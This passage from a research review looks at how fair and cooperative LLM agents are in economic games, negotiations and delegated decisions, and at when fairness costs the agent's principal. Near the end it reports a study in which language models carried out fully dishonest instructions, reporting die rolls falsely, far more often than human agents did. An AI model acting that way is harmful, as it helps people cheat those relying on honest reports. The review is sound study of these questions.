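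However, a model can calculate well and still overuse a shared resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports tests in which 11 models managed a shared resource and answered questions about how quickly it regrows and how much agents can safely take. GPT-4o and o3 answered accurately and kept the resource going for a long time. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and o4-mini had almost perfect scores on several of the questions but exhausted it sooner, so they could apparently work out what restraint required but did not act on it.

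### Compromising with a partner

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, compared 764 people with 800 agents, all built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on a task in which two players decide jointly how much risk to take. Each player picks one of nine places to look for food. Places further along offer more food but a greater chance of meeting a predator. The pair goes to the midpoint of the two choices and shares the outcome equally. Each agent's prompt described it as cautious, neutral or bold.

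Both people and agents moved towards their partner's preferred level of risk. But in a model fitted to their choices, the average weight on the partner's outcome was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents, and for 42% of agents it was zero or negative. People also responded when their partner had just moved towards them, while agents showed no detectable response. The bolder partner conceded more in pairs of people, whereas the more cautious partner conceded more in pairs of agents.

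The agents therefore reached compromises that resembled people's, but without much of the mutual adjustment that people make to reach theirs. This evidence comes from a single model. Its instructions also assigned it an attitude to risk, which may have discouraged it from compromising, while people were given no such instructions.

### Cooperating with a competitor

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Gemini Pro compete repeatedly. In one game, two agents each choose a quantity, and every unit earns an agent 15 points minus the total of both quantities. If both choose 5, each earns 25 points, and neither can earn more by changing only its own quantity. If both choose 3.75, each earns 28.1. But if one raises its quantity to 5.625 while the other stays at 3.75, the first earns 31.6 and the other earns 21.1.

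Both agents started at a quantity of 5. One then dropped to 4, the other followed, and by the fifth round both had settled on 3.75. When the researchers made one agent raise its quantity to 5.625, the other retaliated by going back to 5. It returned to 3.75 after its opponent chose an unusually low quantity.

Yao and colleagues conclude that concern for fairness is central to this behaviour, because it appears in the agents' written reasoning. Self-interest could also explain the behaviour, since a self-interested agent cooperates while it can gain from future rounds and stops at the end. One agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in the ninth round, and in the tenth and final round an agent chose exactly the quantity that maximised its own profit.

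The prompts also influenced the result. Agents asked to consider only the current round played the self-interested equilibrium. Those asked to maximise their total over several rounds changed their choices slowly, and the outcome depended on where they had started. In a related bidding game, the prompt that led to cooperation included an explanation that all the agents would gain by bidding less, and instructions to match low bids and punish high ones.

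Cooperation broke down when a unit was worth much more to one agent than to the other. When the difference was small, both agents still chose similar quantities. Beyond a certain gap, they abruptly switched to maximising their own profit. Yao and colleagues do not report the size of that gap, but they explain the switch by saying that matching the other agent's quantity becomes too expensive. So the agents acted fairly only when it cost them little profit.

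### Negotiating on someone's behalf

Most of these games leave little room for conversation. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each bargained with every other agent over a used chair, a lease and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. GPT-4.5 rated how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs.

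Warm agents reached more deals, and their counterparts rated the experience more highly. In the lease and job negotiations, where trading one issue for another could benefit both sides, warm agents also earned more points on average. They earned fewer points than cold agents in completed deals, so their advantage came from avoiding failed talks, as it did for the fair agents in the experiment by Chawla and colleagues. Agents instructed to be dominant claimed more in the deals they completed.

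A warm agent can still be unfair, for example by demanding most of the money. The people who wrote warm instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways. To address this, *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) proposes that researchers set an agent's warmth and dominance themselves, varying each in small steps while keeping everything else the same. It also proposes testing whether people respond to these traits in a machine as they do in a person, but it reports no new experiment.

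Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents in trades with real consequences. The company gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had its model Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. The employees' agents then negotiated without human involvement and made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees exchanged the goods afterwards.

Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and items, and only one of the runs counted. In two of the others, it randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were substantial, since the median price was $12. In one case, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers competed. Haiku asked $40 for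 the same ruby and sold it for $35.

The participants with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Haiku's deals an average of 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They could see all four sets of results but did not know which model had produced which.

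The participants were colleagues who had volunteered to trade small items for their employer's experiment, so strangers with more at stake might watch prices more closely. But the result shows a weakness in judging an agent's fairness by satisfaction. An unequal outcome may cause no complaints because the person who lost out cannot see what a better agent would have achieved.

### Does behaviour in one setting predict behaviour in another?

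Cooperation can vary greatly between models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models from seven companies. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with identical instructions, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 56.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. Gemini 3 Pro typically cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last, while Claude Opus 4.6 could keep cooperating after a betrayal. The company that made a model helped predict how cooperative it was. A newer model is therefore not necessarily more or less fair than an older one, and results for one company's models may not apply to another's.

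The effect of instructions is just as uneven. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, whether agents cooperated at all depended on the prompts. Yet in Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not significantly improve its prices or its chance of a sale, after Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. Han and colleagues found that giving models generous or selfish personalities, or replacing the pirates with siblings or refugees, changed the models' judgements only in certain cases. Asking whether a share was "fair" instead of "acceptable" made the models accept it less often.

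Details that have nothing to do with fairness can affect how often a model cooperates. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports models' cooperation rates when they could see different amounts of a game's history. In one social dilemma, Llama-4-Scout's rate jumped back and forth between almost zero and 100% as the visible history got longer. In another, it cooperated almost all the time, however much it could see. The model answered without written reasoning, which made its behaviour less stable.

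Llama-3.3-70B did not show a consistent social preference across several of these experiments. It contributed slightly more to the public good than people had in the earlier experiment, but in joint decisions about risk, it gave its partner less weight than people did. It also tended to exhaust a shared resource even though it could calculate how to preserve it. Differences in the prompts may explain part of the inconsistency, but an agent in everyday use will face even more varied instructions.

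None of these experiments measured a model's fairness in a textbook game and then checked whether it treated people fairly in a real task. The closest evidence is a 2026 study by Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, cited in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which reports that models' cooperative profiles predict how well teams of them perform in scientific work. But a team can perform well while treating some of its members, or the people it affects, unfairly. A designer who wants to know whether an agent will divide shifts or negotiate rents fairly has to test it on that task, with the prompt and model that people will encounter.

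## Can a fair agent be exploited, and how fair should it be at its principal's expense?

An agent that treats people fairly in every test may still be a bad choice for its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. A selfish partner may accept the agent's concessions and give nothing back, and whatever the agent gives away out of fairness belongs to the principal. How much it loses to selfish partners depends heavily on which social preferences it has.

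### How a selfish partner drains a fair agent

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 70 points if both cooperate and 30 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the cooperator gets nothing.

Suppose an agent has a β of 0.6 and an α of zero, so it dislikes being ahead but doesn't mind being behind. If its partner cooperates, the agent gets a utility of 70 from cooperating and 100 − 0.6 × 100 = 40 from defecting. If its partner defects, it gets 0 from cooperating and 30 from defecting. It has to move without knowing what the partner will do. If p is the probability it assigns to the partner cooperating, it cooperates when

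70p > 40p + 30(1 − p)

which means when p is above 50%.

Suppose 8 of the agent's last 10 partners cooperated, so its estimate of p starts at 80%. It then plays ten rounds with a partner who always defects, and counts each round as one more observation. Its estimate falls to 8/11, then 8/12, and takes six rounds to reach 50%. In those six rounds the agent earns nothing and its partner earns 600 points.

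If the agent also has an α of 0.6, cooperating with a defector gives it a utility of −60, and it cooperates only if p is above 75%. One defection lowers its estimate to 73%, so it stops cooperating after one round. Tit-for-tat, a simple form of reciprocity, does equally well here. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move.

An agent that maximises the two players' total never stops cooperating, because cooperating with a defector produces 100 points between them and defecting produces only 60.

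| Agent, over ten rounds with a constant defector | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 300 | 300 |
| Dislikes being ahead (β = 0.6) | 120 | 720 |
| Dislikes being ahead and behind (α = β = 0.6) | 270 | 370 |
| Tit-for-tat | 270 | 370 |
| Maximises the total | 0 | 1,000 |

A cleverer partner would cooperate just often enough to keep the agent's estimate above its threshold. In a long game, it could defect almost half the time against the agent with no α, earning about 85 points a round to the agent's 35. Against the agent with an α of 0.6, it could defect only about a quarter of the time, earning an average of 77.5 points to the agent's 52.5. The partner has no reason to try this against tit-for-tat, because defecting every other round would earn it an average of 50 points, less than the 70 from steady cooperation. It gains from defecting only in a final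 round that it knows is coming.

An exploited agent can therefore still get a decent result for its principal. Even 35 points a round is more than the 30 that two selfish agents would get from each other.

### Do people take advantage of cooperative machines?

Karpus and colleagues had people in the United States play one-off games with either another person or an AI. The researchers described the AI as developed to reason similarly to humans. In their trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself alone. In the chicken game, mutual defection is the worst result for both players. In the reciprocity game, the AI takes a risk that can only benefit the other player, who then decides whether to share the proceeds or keep everything.

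| Decision | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts, as first player | 74% | 78% |
| Repays trust, as second player | 75% | 34% |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Cooperates in the chicken game | 69% | 56% |
| Cooperates in the stag hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Shares the proceeds in the reciprocity game | 43% | 22% |

The differences in trusting and in the stag hunt were not significant. A second player with a Fehr–Schmidt utility repays trust if her β is above 0.3, so three-quarters of people acted as if their β was that high towards a person, but only a third did towards an AI.

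People took advantage of the AI when doing so earned them more points. Mistrust doesn't explain this, because second players already knew that the AI had trusted them, and before the game they had expected cooperation from an AI about as often as from a person (83% and 79%). A wish to beat the machine doesn't explain it well either. In the stag hunt, someone who defects against a cooperator finishes ahead of the other player but earns 50 points instead of 100, and few people did that.

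Weaker guilt probably made this easier. People who exploited a kind partner in the reciprocity game felt significantly less guilty if the partner was an AI. *People show envy, not guilt, when making decisions with machines* (de Melo and Gratch, 2015) and *People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) had reached the same conclusion. *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which people felt less guilt towards computers and offered them less, but unfair offers from a computer made them just as envious as unfair offers from a person.

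The AI in most of these games had no use for money, so people who kept its share hurt nobody in particular. When Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI earned money for an institution, those participants still exploited it in the trust game. In the ChatGPT experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, a specific person kept the machine's winnings, and people still returned less to it. A principal therefore can't count on other people's sympathy to protect a generous agent.

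The pattern is common, but it varies between countries. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites a survey by March of more than 90 experiments, in which people tended to act more selfishly when computer players were present. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. There, 66% of second players repaid a person's trust and 56% repaid an AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated with humans and AIs at almost identical rates. People in Japan who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States.

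The Japanese results are consistent with either a smaller gap or no gap. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019) studied people from both countries and found a bias against machines. The bias shrank when the machine's virtual face suggested that it shared the participant's culture, and disappeared when the machine showed cooperative emotions, such as joy after both sides had cooperated.

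Making an agent more generous doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Agents that acted fairly attracted as much cooperation as people did, while selfish and altruistic agents did not. This matches the arithmetic above, in which an agent that always cooperates gives a selfish partner no reason to change.

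### Who pays to punish?

Fair agents could also defend themselves as a group by fining anyone who exploits them. In the five-player public goods game described earlier, a lone free-rider gets $34 and each of the four contributors gets $24. Suppose each contributor can pay 50 cents to fine the free-rider $1.50.

| Contributors who punish | Free-rider gets | Each punisher gets | Each contributor who doesn't punish gets |
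|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $28.00 | $23.50 | – |
| 3 | $29.50 | $23.50 | $24.00 |
| 2 | $31.00 | $23.50 | $24.00 |
| 0 | $34.00 | – | $24.00 |

The free-rider would get $30 by contributing, so it takes three punishers to make free-riding unprofitable. But each contributor is 50 cents better off leaving the punishment to the others, so second-order free-riders can displace the punishers here too. The problem is mildest when everyone contributes, because punishers then have nobody to fine and earn as much as the rest. It gets worse again whenever someone free-rides, deliberately or by mistake.

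Inequity aversion gives contributors only a limited reason to punish a free-rider. If nobody else punishes, a contributor who pays 50 cents to do so gets $1 closer to the free-rider but falls 50 cents behind each of the three other contributors. Her total disadvantage grows by 50 cents, so she won't punish however much she dislikes being behind (her α). If the other three do punish, joining them brings her $1 closer to the free-rider and ends her 50-cent lead over each of the three. With a β of 0.6 (her dislike of being ahead), punishing is worth the money only if her α is above 1.1. In Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution, only one person in ten has an α that high.

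A designer who controls all the agents can make them punish unfair offers, but in an open system, changing the rules may work better. *Evolution of collective fairness in complex networks through degree-based role assignment* (Teixeira, Santos and colleagues, 2021) simulates an ultimatum game in which one proposer makes an offer to a group of responders, and the offer stands if enough of them accept. A single responder can block the deal if the rules require everyone's consent, but not under majority voting.

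The simulated agents cared only about payoffs and copied neighbours who were more successful. Offers became fairer and average payoffs rose when agents with few connections were more likely to propose. Stricter voting rules reduced the unfairness that resulted when well-connected agents usually proposed.

### When selfish learners meet fair ones

With only two parties, an agent can influence a selfish partner at less loss to itself by making its own cooperation depend on what the partner does. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) studied whether agents can learn to do this in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*. In their main game, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. A strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round.

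After each repeated game, a player considers a slightly different strategy. A selfish learner adopts it if it would raise the learner's own payoff. A fair learner usually adopts strategies that raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs are close, and strategies that narrow the gap when their payoffs are far apart.

When both learners were selfish, only about 6% of 100,000 simulated pairs ended up cooperating, and most of the others settled on mutual defection. Replacing one selfish learner in each pair with a fair one led most pairs to cooperate.

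Suppose both players start by always defecting. Their payoffs are equal, so the fair learner tries to raise the total by cooperating occasionally, which at first loses it points. It starts to influence its partner once it cooperates more often after the partner has cooperated than after the partner has defected. If it cooperates 70% of the time after cooperation and 10% after defection, the partner can raise its chance of receiving 2 points by 60 percentage points by cooperating. The partner gives up 1 point to do this and gains 1.2 on average, so even a selfish learner now does better by cooperating.

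Both tests were necessary. A learner that considered only the total payoff tended to cooperate unconditionally while its selfish partner defected. One that considered only the gap between payoffs reached equal but low payoffs. A learner that considered both the gap and its own payoff did about as well as a purely self-interested one.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the more successful learning rule spread through a population. Selfish learning took over when learners had fewer than about 20 chances to revise their strategies. With more than about 60, fair learning took over even if it started out rare. Between those numbers, the result depended on which rule was more common at the start. In this model, a repeated game lasts 1,000 rounds on average, so even 20 revisions represent a long relationship. An agent that deals with each person once or twice gains little from fair learning in this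 way.

Fair learning also failed to take over in some games where two selfish learners already achieved the highest total but divided it unequally. Its success depends on earning more on average, and dividing the same total more equally doesn't raise that average.

The partner also has to respond to incentives, and people do so only up to a point. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer program. One program was generous, and another was designed to take the larger share of any gains. People would have earned the most against either program by cooperating in every round. Their cooperation rate started at 31% and ended at 85% with the generous program and 33% with the other. An agent that pushes for a larger share may therefore fail to get people to cooperate, even when cooperating would benefit them.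 But the difference between the programs disappeared when people knew they were playing against a computer, so an agent that people recognise as a machine may gain less from being fair.

### Whose money does a fair agent give away?

Concessions that raise the principal's own payoff are consistent with loyalty. With the acceptance rates used earlier, this covers offers of up to 40%. Raising the offer from 40% to an even split costs the principal a tenth of the sum in each deal. If the other party is desperate and will accept 10%, an even split costs the principal 40% of the sum. Fairness therefore costs the principal most when the other party is weakest and most needs it. In other cases, fairness may not reduce the principal's payoff. In the experiment by Chawla and colleagues, fair agents earned about as many points for their own side as selfish ones did.

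The argument for full loyalty is that the money belongs to the principal, so an agent shouldn't give any of it away without permission. The other party can refuse a bad deal or send an agent too. Loyalty is also easier to check, since an agent that weighs fairness can excuse a poor deal as a fair one. And if one company's agents concede more than its competitors', customers have a reason to switch, so supporters of full loyalty can argue that weaker parties should be protected by laws that bind everyone.

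This argument is weakest where the other party can't refuse or doesn't know what is at stake. It also depends on principals wanting only money. Two agents that pursue only money can end up with 30 points each in the prisoner's dilemma, when their principals could have had 70.

A second position is that fairness limits an agent's loyalty to its principal. A lawyer must pursue a client's interests but may not forge documents to do so. Similarly, an agent could seek the best deal without lying or offering less than, say, 30%. That minimum costs the principal nothing with people who would hold out for 40% anyway. With the desperate person, it raises the offer from 10% to 30%, which costs the principal a fifth of the sum. The minimum is hard to choose because what people accept varies so much between societies. There is little case for setting it above half, because people find it more appropriate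 to reject very generous offers from a machine.

Designers could also let the principal decide how fair the agent should be. Someone selling a car to a friend may want to split the gains, while a charity buying medicine may want to save every dollar. This respects the principal, who pays for any generosity, but gives no say to the other party, who loses out if the agent is greedy. It also works only if principals have stable views about fairness and can put them into instructions.

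### What people tell their agents to do

De Melo and colleagues tested whether people instruct an agent to behave as they would themselves. In one experiment, 197 people in the United States divided 20 lottery tickets, either directly or by programming an agent with the offer. They played the ultimatum game and the impunity game, in which a responder who refuses gets nothing but the proposer still keeps their share. People offered an average of 7.2 tickets when they programmed an agent and 6.4 when they played directly, a difference of about 4% of the total.

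In another experiment, 198 people received offers of only 2 or 3 tickets. Those who played directly accepted 62% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had programmed an agent in advance. Programming an agent made people refuse low offers more often, as well as make more generous offers themselves. Each extra refusal lost them tickets in both games. Offering more lost them tickets in the impunity game, but in the ultimatum game it may have made up for the loss by making acceptance more likely. Refusing in the impunity game doesn't even punish the proposer, so an agent that only maximized its principal's tickets would have overridden what many of these people asked for.

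People who stated their decisions in advance, without any agent, showed a similar concern for fairness, so the machine itself doesn't seem to be the cause. De Melo and colleagues suggest that planning for every possible offer leads people to rely on general rules about what is fair. In a longer negotiation against a tough opponent, people who acted through an agent were less likely to give in or reach a deal.

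Other experiments had different results. De Melo and colleagues cite one negotiation study in which people were more demanding when they acted through an agent, and another in which programming brought people's decisions closer to game theory. The study of the collective-risk dilemma describes an experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which people could choose a human agent to divide money for them, and tended to choose the agents who gave away the least. The collective-risk study itself found more prosocial behaviour when people delegated to artificial agents.

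Delegation can also make dishonesty easier. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. People cheated much more when they could give a machine a broad goal, such as favouring profit over accuracy, than when they reported the rolls themselves. Language models also followed fully dishonest instructions far more often than human agents did. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

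People may act more fairly when they have to specify each decision, and less fairly when they can choose a goal or a representative without specifying the details. This would explain most of these results, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that people's views on which tactics a representative should use can also change, often dramatically, after they have dealt with an artificial agent.

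If the explanation is right, a setting labelled "maximise my profit" would produce more selfish agents than a list of specific offers to accept or refuse, even if the same people filled in both. So a designer who lets principals choose how fair the agent will be still influences that choice by how they ask the question. Because people given a broad goal often use it to cheat, a ban on lying has to be built in rather than left to the principal.
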